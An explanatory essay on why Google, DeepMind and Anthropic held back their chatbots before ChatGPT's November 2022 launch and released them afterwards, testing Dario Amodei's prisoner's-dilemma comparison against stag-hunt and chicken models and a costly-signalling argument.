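# The ChatGPT launch and the end of restraint at Google and Anthropic, 2022–2023

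## What happened in 2022 and 2023, and why is it called a prisoner's dilemma?

OpenAI opened its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November 2022. Google and Anthropic already had working chatbots, LaMDA and an early version of Claude, but had chosen not to put them into general use. Less than four months later, both companies had begun opening a chatbot to the public, as had Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since compared his decision in 2022 to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better for itself by making a choice that leaves them all worse off if everyone makes it.

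The four companies started from different positions. Google ran the world's main search engine, and in 2017 its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind all of these chatbots. OpenAI was a research laboratory that had mostly served software developers. Microsoft supplied the computing power for OpenAI's training and owned Bing, a minor rival to Google's search engine. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021. It had about 50 staff and said safety research was a major reason it existed.

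### Timeline

- January 2020: Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, described Meena, a Google chatbot that could talk about any subject.
- 18 May 2021: With Google's blog post *LaMDA*, the company introduced a successor, whose name stands for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, but offered the public no access to it.
- 18 November 2021: OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist for GPT-3, its text-generating model, so that developers in supported countries could start building on it at once.
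- Spring 2022: Anthropic trained the first Claude and kept it for safety research, by the account in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).
- 25 August 2022: Google began admitting small groups of US users to an app for trying out its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).
- Mid-November 2022: Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could. The source is a Reuters report that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026.
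- 30 November 2022: OpenAI (2022) put ChatGPT on an open website as a free research preview.
- December 2022: Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, as Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times.
- 6 February 2023: Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard, a Google chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and opened it to "trusted testers".
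- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) added a chat function to Bing, using a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT's, with a limited preview and a waitlist.
- 14 March 2023: Anthropic offered Claude to customers who requested access, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023).
- 21 March 2023: Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, opened Bard to sign-ups in the United States and the United Kingdom.

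Two of these entries are less certain than the rest. Anthropic dates the training of the first Claude to the spring of 2022, while Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile of the company, says it finished in the summer. Either date is about three months or more before ChatGPT, so the order of events is the same. "Code red" is the press's name for Google's internal emergency response. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said he had not used the phrase himself, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny the episode. Three years later, the headline of Goldman (2025), *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, still credited Pichai with the declaration.

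### What a chatbot is, and what counts as releasing one

Each of these products runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Hsiao and Collins, the Google executives who opened Bard to the public, called it a "prediction engine". Given some text, it picks a likely next word, then another, until the reply is complete. It doesn't always pick the most likely word, because that would make its replies dull.

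A text predictor is not automatically good at conversation, and the companies addressed this in different ways. Google's researchers trained Meena on 40 billion words from public social media conversations. OpenAI started from a general model that had finished training in early 2022, and only then trained it for conversation. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies from the model by quality, and OpenAI adjusted the model towards the kind of reply that ranked highly, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

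A company can only choose to hold back if it has something to release, so it matters how good the early chatbots were. Adiwardana and colleagues asked human judges whether each chatbot reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, since a bot that always answers "I don't know" makes sense but is useless. They then averaged the percentages of replies that met each standard. The full version of Google's chatbot Meena scored 79%, which was 23 points higher than the existing chatbots in the comparison and 7 points lower than people. This is good evidence that Google could build a fluent chatbot by early 2020, but weak evidence that it had one fit for the public, because neither question covered offensive replies and the judges relied on common sense to notice false ones.

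Companies gave outsiders different degrees of access to such systems. Google published a research paper on Meena with sample conversations. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to developers through an API, which let their software send text to the model and get text back, and it could review an application before it went live and monitor for misuse afterwards. Google invited "trusted testers" to try Bard, and Anthropic invited Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo to a closed trial of Claude. People could register for Google's AI Test Kitchen, but *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* (Chung, 2022) listed just three LaMDA demonstrations: one for imagining a place, one for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, and one for talking only about dogs. Visitors to the ChatGPT website could type more or less anything, though OpenAI tried to block some kinds of request.

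In the game-theory comparison, a company releases a chatbot when it lets the general public hold open-ended conversations with it, and holds back when it keeps a working chatbot from them. By this definition, Google was still holding back with its AI Test Kitchen. Bing and Bard count as releases despite their waitlists, because Microsoft planned to reach millions of people within weeks and Google was letting the public sign up. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, described Google's move as an attempt to counter Microsoft's early lead. Claude is a doubtful case. Quora's users could reach it through an app, Poe, but VentureBeat called the public rollout muted and found it unclear how many people had access to Anthropic's own chat interface. Anthropic's release could therefore reasonably be dated later than 14 March 2023.

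### Amodei's comparison

The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma comes from Perrigo's interviews at Anthropic. Perrigo reported that Amodei used it to describe the decision not to release Claude in 2022, and summarised Amodei's view that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly. Amodei said he wanted to "change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma" and everyone has an incentive to do the right thing.

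Amodei tried to get there through what he called a "race to the top". Anthropic had pledged not to release systems above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safety measures, and he hoped this would press competitors to make similar pledges and eventually lead to binding regulation. He wanted to change companies' interests, rather than ask companies to act against those interests. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Perrigo that voluntary commitments of this kind could easily give way to the profit motive, and that governments should build the rules around them.

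Perrigo summarized the dilemma as individual incentives leading to a worse result for the group. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but also of other games in which the players should act quite differently.

### Three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about, not only money. Perrigo judged that withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but Amodei also cared about not starting a race, and he told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right. The lost billions are only one part of Anthropic's payoff, so they don't show which choice had the higher total. A dominant strategy is a choice that is better for a player whatever the other players do.

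Suppose that companies A and B each have a working chatbot and must each hold back or release. Four outcomes are possible for A:

- T is its payoff from releasing alone.
- R is its payoff when both hold back.
- P is its payoff when both release.
- S is its payoff from holding back alone.

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff, as New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Each cell in the tables lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking determines which game it is.

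In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B holds back, company A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back. A does better by releasing in both cases, so releasing is its dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

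According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences that gave the game its name, to explain it to psychologists. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The numbers above meet this condition, since 6 is more than 5.

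In a stag hunt, the payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep hunting it, while either can catch a hare alone. The textbook *Making Good Choices* gives the more familiar example of group work that succeeds only if every member contributes.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B releases, A does better by releasing, getting 2 instead of 0. Both holding back and both releasing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by switching alone. Each company would wait if it were sure the other would too, so a stag hunt goes wrong when the companies don't trust each other.

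Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Its payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P.

| Chicken | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, A does better to release if B holds back, getting 5 instead of 3. But if B releases, A does better to hold back and get 1, because both get 0 if both release. This game would fit if companies thought that one public chatbot was tolerable and a race between several was the worst outcome.

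The games also differ in how a company should respond to a rumour that its rival is about to release. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. With the stag hunt numbers, A's expected payoff is 4q from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, from releasing, so holding back is better only when q is above two thirds. In chicken, A expects 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1, from holding back and 5q from releasing, so releasing is better only when q is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3q from holding back and 4q + 1 from releasing, so releasing is better for every value of q. The exact thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but the directions do not. The rumour can push a company into releasing in a stag hunt and deter it from releasing in chicken. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma it should not change the choice, because the company ought to be releasing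 already.

### The two inequalities

Releasing was therefore dominant only if it was better both when the rival held back (T > R) and when the rival released (P > S).

| Game | If the rival holds back | If the rival releases | Is releasing dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Release (T > R) | Release (P > S) | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Hold back (R > T) | Release (P > S) | No |
| Chicken | Release (T > R) | Hold back (S > P) | No |

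Neither fact implies the other, and people who invoke the prisoner's dilemma often give evidence for only one. A recent example is Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which is about the pace of AI development, not chatbots. Its central point is that a laboratory that slows down alone will do worse than if it had kept racing with the others. That means S is below P, which is as true of a stag hunt as of a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, laboratories need only a credible assurance that the others will slow down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so someone has to enforce it or change the payoffs.

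Even if releasing is each company's best choice whatever its rivals do, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if each company also prefers the world in which all hold back to the one in which all release (R above P). A company that thought public use of chatbots was good in itself might prefer that all release, and would then release without regret whatever its rivals did. The companies' rankings could also differ. Google had a search business to protect and Anthropic had almost no business, so one could have faced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma while the other faced those of a stag hunt.

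None of the three laboratories had put its chatbot on an open website before 30 November 2022. What they did and said before that date is mainly evidence about whether T was greater than R, and what they did afterwards is mainly evidence about whether P was greater than S.

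## Why did Google keep its chatbots from the public?

Between 2020 and 2022, Google's managers declined several times to let the public talk to a chatbot, often against the wishes of the engineers who had built it. The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023 that relies partly on unnamed employees. Its sources spoke after ChatGPT had made the refusals look like mistakes, so any statements from the time deserve more weight.

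### The decisions, from Meena to AI Test Kitchen

The chatbot Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns. Some colleagues were uneasy about the risks of chatbots because of Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler.

When Google first described Meena to the public in January 2020, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) said the company was not offering outsiders a demo for the time being because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased. Google was, however, considering sharing Meena's checkpoint, the file of trained values that would let other researchers run the model, and might do so in the coming months.

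Meena's team wanted at least a limited release. OpenAI had set a precedent by giving researchers a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, while at first keeping the program from the public. Google's leadership rejected the proposal because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. Pichai had announced the seven principles, which included a commitment that AI tools be "built and tested for safety", in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract for using AI to identify and track potential drone targets. A Google spokesman told the Journal, more vaguely, that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

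Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer also looked for a way to put it into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people a month used for simple tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but executives did not release a public demo.

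Pichai showed LaMDA on stage at Google's annual conference in May 2021. The audience heard two prerecorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered first as the dwarf planet Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had put the examples together only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai, which suggests that the appearance was not part of a detailed launch plan. Google said it hoped to use the technology in Assistant, Search and Workspace, its office software, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020*.

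Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the idea once his conclusions began to cause controversy inside Google. His account may be biased, because it makes him the cause of the decision and Google had fired him by the time he gave it. In the reply reported by the Journal, Google said that his concerns lacked merit and that he had broken rules on employment and data security, but it neither confirmed nor denied that it had considered a release.

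Part of the story fits what happened in public. Google unveiled AI Test Kitchen at that same conference, according to PPC Land's report on a 2026 interview with Pichai. When the app began admitting people that August, it offered only three narrow LaMDA demonstrations. Google may have cut a broader release down to this one, or Lemoine may have been describing an early version of the same plan. Either way, Google chose a format that gave users little room to push the chatbot into bad responses.

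### Character.AI

Google's refusal to release LaMDA to the public frustrated De Freitas and Shazeer, who knew how to build it, and they prepared to leave and start a company. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November.

In 2022 the new company opened its service, Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbots that play roles such as Socrates or a psychologist. Shazeer later said of Google that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

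Character.AI is a difficulty for any account of the episode that assumes a fixed set of companies. Its founders left Google to release a chatbot because Google would not. Anyone could use the central design, the transformer, because Google's own researchers had published it. An agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back would not have bound Character.AI, which had no search engine or established brand to protect.

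### Sparrow and caution at DeepMind

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, also kept its own chatbot, Sparrow, as a research project. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), which came out ten weeks before ChatGPT, describes Sparrow's training. Like ChatGPT, Sparrow learned from people's preferences among alternative replies. The researchers also wrote rules for it, such as not making threatening statements and not claiming to be a person. Paid participants then tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules, and DeepMind used those conversations to train a separate model to detect violations. The researchers then used that model in training Sparrow. Sparrow could also search Google for evidence to support its answers.

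Sparrow did better than simpler methods but was still not reliable. When participants asked a factual question, it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for the original dialogue model. That 8% does not describe ordinary conversation, but a public website would attract plenty of people who would try the same thing. Geoffrey Irving, the lead author, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because "it has a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He also thought that talking to people was useful for safety in the long run, so he saw a drawback to keeping the system in the laboratory.

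Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was also cautious in public. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told TIME in a profile published in January 2023. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so Hassabis was not criticising OpenAI's launch.

The profile also reports that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial for a limited group, at some point in 2023. It was taking its time to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and Hassabis said it was right to be cautious about that. By 6 February, he had told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that the company was working on a competitor to ChatGPT (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). In the spring he told the writer Sebastian Mallaby "This is wartime", according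 to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hassabis had asked the whole field to slow down and was cautious about chatbots himself, but he still chose to compete once OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

### Safety and fairness standards

Safety is the explanation for Google's restraint with the best evidence from before ChatGPT. Google gave safety and bias as its reason for withholding a Meena demo in January 2020, when it had no failure to excuse. Nemade's account of the internal refusal, three years later, matches this. Irving gave much the same reason for Sparrow in 2022. Google executives still cited risks after ChatGPT appeared. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) quotes James Manyika, a senior vice president, on the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" that the company had to be thoughtful about.

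It is harder to tell how strict the standard was, because Google's published evaluation of Meena did not cover safety. Outsiders could not judge how far the chatbot fell short or what score would have been good enough. The principles were also broad enough that a manager who disliked the project for some other reason could have cited them against it.

Google's standard for releasing chatbots also changed. In early 2023 the company said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product, and that it wanted testers to have Bard, even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. It also said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years. A better model may explain part of the change, but the public excitement that Google cited doesn't make a chatbot safer.

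### Reputation

Apart from any harm to users, Google had several reasons to worry about the bad publicity a chatbot could bring. Tay had embarrassed Microsoft. In late 2020, Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and for complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In May 2021 it promised to double its AI ethics group, and Pichai demonstrated LaMDA a week later.

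Lemoine's dispute with Google followed in June 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Google put him on paid leave for leaking confidential information and for a series of provocative acts, including trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. Google was right that LaMDA was not sentient, and AI researchers who disagreed about most other things agreed on this. The dispute still drew weeks of attention to a product that nobody outside the company could use.

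The Journal's sources, including current and former employees, said these episodes left executives wary of what public demos could do to the company's reputation. Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, gave the most direct explanation at a staff meeting about a week after ChatGPT's launch. A popular employee question was whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Dean answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and so was moving "more conservatively", according to the CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Pichai added that mistakes would hurt Google more, because people have to be able to trust its answers.

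Dean was defending a decision to staff who disagreed with it, so he had an interest in presenting delay as a policy. But a manager who only wanted to make the company look good would more likely have talked about protecting users, so his admission is fairly credible. Lemoine's story about May 2022, if true, would be stronger evidence because it ties a particular dispute to a particular cancelled release.

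### Search advertising

Outsiders point first to commercial reasons. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, and people have less reason to click on ads when a chatbot has already answered their question. Amr Awadallah, who had worked at Google and then founded a startup with similar technology, told Grant and Metz that if Google answered every query perfectly, "you won't click on any ads". Google also depends on the websites it searches, which lose visitors when a chatbot summarizes their content. Executives said internally that any such product must not upset the owners of those sites.

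Most of the evidence that concern for the search business influenced these decisions is indirect. Awadallah was describing Google's incentives from outside, as the head of a potential competitor. The Journal's sources said executives were worried about the search business, but the report doesn't connect that worry to any one refusal. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who also worked at Google, gives the closest thing to inside testimony. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* he recalls that perhaps half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics", who said LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and was "going to undermine our search business". But he was speaking some years later, as head of AI at Microsoft, a Google competitor. ITPro also contradicts itself about when he left Google, saying that he still worked there when ChatGPT launched but had started his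 next company months earlier.

The timing of the refusals suggests that protecting advertising was not the main reason. In 2020 Meena's team was asking for a limited release of a research system, which could hardly have cost Google much revenue. Executives also refused a public demo in Assistant, which was a safer place than search for a chatbot, as 9to5Google argued, because people expect less accuracy from it and its mistakes are often less critical. And from early 2022 Google had internal demonstrations of search pages with AI-written answers, according to Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, so it was at least exploring how to change its main product. The fear of losing advertising better explains why Google didn't release a full chatbot to everyone.

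Concern for advertising revenue gave Google a reason to hold back its chatbot while no rival had released one, but a reason to release it once a rival had. Suppose a free chatbot would draw away a tenth of the searches that carry advertisements. If no rival has released one, Google loses those searches only by releasing its own. If a rival has, the searches are leaving anyway, and Google's own chatbot may keep some of those users with Google.

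### Product quality

In an April 2026 podcast interview reported by PPC Land, Pichai said Google had "even conceived the product, which is ChatGPT", in the form of LaMDA, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic at a level". He added that Google, after years of measuring search results rigorously, "had a higher bar, maybe," for acceptable quality. Pichai was speaking in hindsight and had the most responsibility for the decision, and his explanation is more comfortable than fear for the company's image or its advertising.

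Dean told staff in December 2022 that the technology wasn't yet ready for a broad rollout, and that factual errors mattered especially in products like search. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. A Google spokesman similarly said that a research prototype is a long way from something dependable and safe enough for daily use.

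Quality overlaps with safety, since a toxic chatbot is both unsafe and a poor product, but the difference matters for the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. That comparison assumes that Google had a working chatbot and chose not to release it. If its managers thought the chatbot didn't work well enough, they were delaying an unfinished product, as companies often do, and the payoff from releasing alone (T) would have been low even if the chatbot was safe. De Freitas, Shazeer and Suleyman all thought it was good enough to ship, so Google's staff disagreed about its quality at the time.

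While Google kept its chatbots from the public, it was already using the same kind of technology in its search engine. Pichai credits two transformer-based models, BERT and MUM, with some of the biggest improvements in search quality of that period. Dean said the company had so far used language models "under the covers". Users got some of the benefit without being able to hold open-ended conversations, which carried most of the risk.

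### Which of these reasons involve rivals?

Three of the explanations have little to do with what OpenAI or Anthropic might do. Google had safety standards for what a chatbot could say to users, feared that a bad answer would damage its reputation, and had a quality bar for LaMDA to meet. Each would have been a reason to wait even if no other company had been working on chatbots. Dean did compare Google with small startups, but his point was that Google had more to lose, whatever the startups did.

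Rivals come up more often in arguments for making the chatbots public. Meena's team asked for the kind of limited release that OpenAI had made. Nemade described Google as struggling to balance how much risk to take against "maintaining thought leadership in the world", which implies staying ahead of rivals. Pichai seems to have put a low value on being first. In February 2023 he reminded employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market and had earned users' trust over time. By then Google could no longer be first, so this is weak evidence of what he thought in 2021.

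Advertising is the exception, because releasing a chatbot puts less ad revenue at risk once a rival has one. The risk to reputation may also fall, though by less. The first company to release a flawed chatbot takes most of the criticism, and later ones can point to a product that people already use and whose flaws they forgive.

The clearest case of anyone at Google or DeepMind reasoning about competitors before ChatGPT is DeepMind's decision to publish the Chinchilla paper in early 2022. The paper showed that many leading models had been trained inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. One reason they went ahead was that "we weren't the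 only people to know".

None of the people quoted on Google's refusals to release LaMDA described them as conditional restraint, meaning that Google would hold back only as long as its rivals did. The reasons they gave suggest that before ChatGPT, Google preferred everyone holding back to releasing alone (R above T), the opposite of what a prisoner's dilemma requires. Those reasons are much weaker evidence of what Google would prefer once someone else had released a chatbot.

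## Why did Anthropic withhold Claude in 2022?

In 2026, Amodei told an interviewer that Anthropic had withheld Claude for fear of starting an arms race, and had released it once another company had started one. Anthropic's written explanation from March 2023 was more modest than his. No one at Google has described Google as waiting for a rival to go first.

### What Anthropic had, and when

Anthropic dates the first Claude to the spring of 2022. Perrigo dates both the model and Amodei's decision not to release it to that summer. The dates could refer to different stages of training, but neither account explains the difference.

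A later remark by Amodei fits the summer date better. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, he said that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months. Six months before the release on 14 March 2023 is mid-September 2022, while the end of spring is more than nine months before it. He was probably counting from when Anthropic could have launched.

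Perrigo reported that staff were in awe of the new chatbot and that Amodei had never seen anything nearly as powerful. These are insiders' impressions, published two years later, and they don't show how Claude compared with what Google or OpenAI had in their laboratories. In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were.

Anthropic was also in a better position to wait than most startups. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board may legally weigh investors' returns against a separate mission, and Amodei argues that the company's structure gives it more leeway to sacrifice profits for safety. Some of its earliest money came from investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did. These investors were probably less likely than others to press for an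 early launch.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained the decision in March 2023 while discussing capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. It said that it generally did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating the most advanced capabilities even without publishing. It gave the example of Claude, for which it had decided to put safety research ahead of public deployment.

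In the rest of the statement, Anthropic argued that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic also expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level, so researchers who used only small models might never see them. But training large models for safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and Anthropic said it had to make every effort to avoid that. Keeping Claude internal was one way to do the research without attracting publicity.

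By 2024 the emphasis had changed. Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, but that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". In the Council on Foreign Relations interview the following year, he said Anthropic was not sure of the safety properties of such a new technology, or that it wanted to be the company that started a race. In February 2026 he connected the two reasons, saying on a podcast that an arms race might not have left Anthropic enough time to build these systems safely (The Singju Post, 2026).

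In its 2023 statement, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems, but it presented this as a general danger and did not connect it to Claude. The passage on Claude comes closest to this fear when it mentions a reluctance to show off advanced capabilities. That reluctance makes little sense unless Anthropic expected others to react to what they saw, so the later explanation is close to the earlier one. I would call it a stronger and more flattering version of the old reason rather than a new one.

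The setting of the later accounts may explain some of the change. At the Council, its president, Michael Froman, told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, and asked for specific examples. In 2026 the podcast's host, Nikhil Kamath, told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good. Amodei answered both men with the story of the withheld chatbot, which is a better answer if Anthropic gave up a fortune to prevent an arms race than if it wanted the model for research. The 2023 statement was also public relations, since Anthropic published it six days before it offered Claude to customers.

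None of these explanations dates from 2022. The closest thing to evidence from before ChatGPT is an online forum post, written well over a year later, in which the writer recalled a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. According to the writer, Anthropic planned to train models at or beyond the best available for safety research, but to release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to release something better first. In the same wider debate, an Anthropic employee said that such remarks were general thoughts about strategy and had never been commitments. If the recollection is accurate, Amodei was already thinking about release in terms of what rivals did a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

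### When Claude could go out

Anthropic also said in its 2023 statement that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available system had narrowed.

In the summer of 2022, Claude was well ahead of the best public systems, so releasing it would have shown the public, investors and competitors something new. ChatGPT raised the level of public systems, and releasing the same Claude afterward would have revealed much less. OpenAI had in effect met Anthropic's condition for a release, without Anthropic having to change Claude.

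Anthropic's restraint was conditional. It held back while its rivals did, and stopped holding back when one of them released a comparable chatbot. If Amodei had thought Claude was too dangerous for the public, ChatGPT would have given him no reason to change his mind, because a competitor's launch doesn't make Claude safer. The safety doubts he mentioned in 2025 complicate this a little. Anthropic continued its internal testing after the summer, and the results might have reassured it by March regardless of what OpenAI did. But in 2023 it gave the gap, not the tests, as its reason for going ahead.

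Amodei's 2026 account makes the condition sound more like a plan, though this depends on the transcription. In The Singju Post's version, Anthropic "waited until someone else did". NDTV, an Indian news channel, quoted the same remark as "we waited, someone else did", after which Amodei said that the arms race had begun and Anthropic could now release its model. The first wording suggests that Anthropic had decided in advance to follow the first company to launch. The second gives only the order of events, so Anthropic may have had no plan for what to do if a rival went first.

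Amodei also called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning a gap between what laboratories can already do and what the public has seen. The first company to release a powerful chatbot reveals the gap to everyone, and nobody can hide it again. On this view the first release does most of the damage and the second does little, so a company can refuse to go first and then go second without contradicting itself. The argument is weakest in assuming that the second release does little damage, because another strong competitor can speed up a race it didn't start. Some critics thought Anthropic had done that.

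The condition was also vague, since Anthropic didn't say how it would measure the gap or how small the gap had to be. "Smaller" implies that some gap remained, and one reader of the statement inferred, without being sure, that Claude was still a little ahead of the public systems when it came out. A rule like this does much more to prevent sudden leaps than to restrain steady competition. If several companies followed it, and each released a model slightly better than the last public one, the public level would keep rising in small steps.

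It is also unclear which rivals counted. Character.AI also opened its chatbots to the public in 2022, but Amodei doesn't mention it in any of these accounts. The trigger seems to have been a public chatbot that was near Claude's level or drew enough attention to start a race.

Under conditional restraint, a company prefers to hold back while others do (R above T) and to release once others release (P above S), as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would have done better to release Claude in the summer of 2022, when no comparable chatbot was public. Amodei's own comparison to a prisoner's dilemma therefore fits the money and fame on offer better than it fits what he said he wanted overall.

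### Delay as a costly signal

In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that treated Anthropic's delay as evidence of the company's intentions. Helen Toner, one of the paper's co-authors, was also a member of OpenAI's board. *Decoding Intentions* argues that governments and companies can use costly signals to show that they mean what they say about AI.

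Anyone can say that they care about safety, so the statement alone carries little information. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. CSET distinguished four ways in which the cost can arise:

- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models.
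- Sunk costs: the sender accepts the cost from the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender will keep paying in the future, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can earn the money back, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Toner and her co-authors classified Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic had given up future revenue that it could not recover. They argued that by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. They thought Anthropic wanted to promote norms for the industry, not to win back the losses through a larger market share.

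A delay shows that a company cares about something besides money only if a company that cared solely about money would not have delayed. Suppose a delay costs a company 10 in lost revenue and earns it 4 in reputation. A company that cares only about money will not delay, because it would lose 6. A company that also values avoiding a race at 8 will delay, because 4 plus 8 is more than 10. Anyone who sees the delay can then infer that the company has motives other than money. But if the reputation were worth 12, both companies would delay, and outsiders could not tell them apart.

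So the argument assumes that Anthropic did not expect to earn the cost back, and there is some reason to doubt this. Perrigo reported that many people in the AI safety community saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and acclaim. The company's reputation for caution mostly survived while it raised more than $7 billion, though nobody has shown that the reputation brought in the money. If it did, the delay was closer to a reducible cost than an installment cost, and is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives. But Anthropic could hardly have known in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI would launch a chatbot so soon and make the delay famous.

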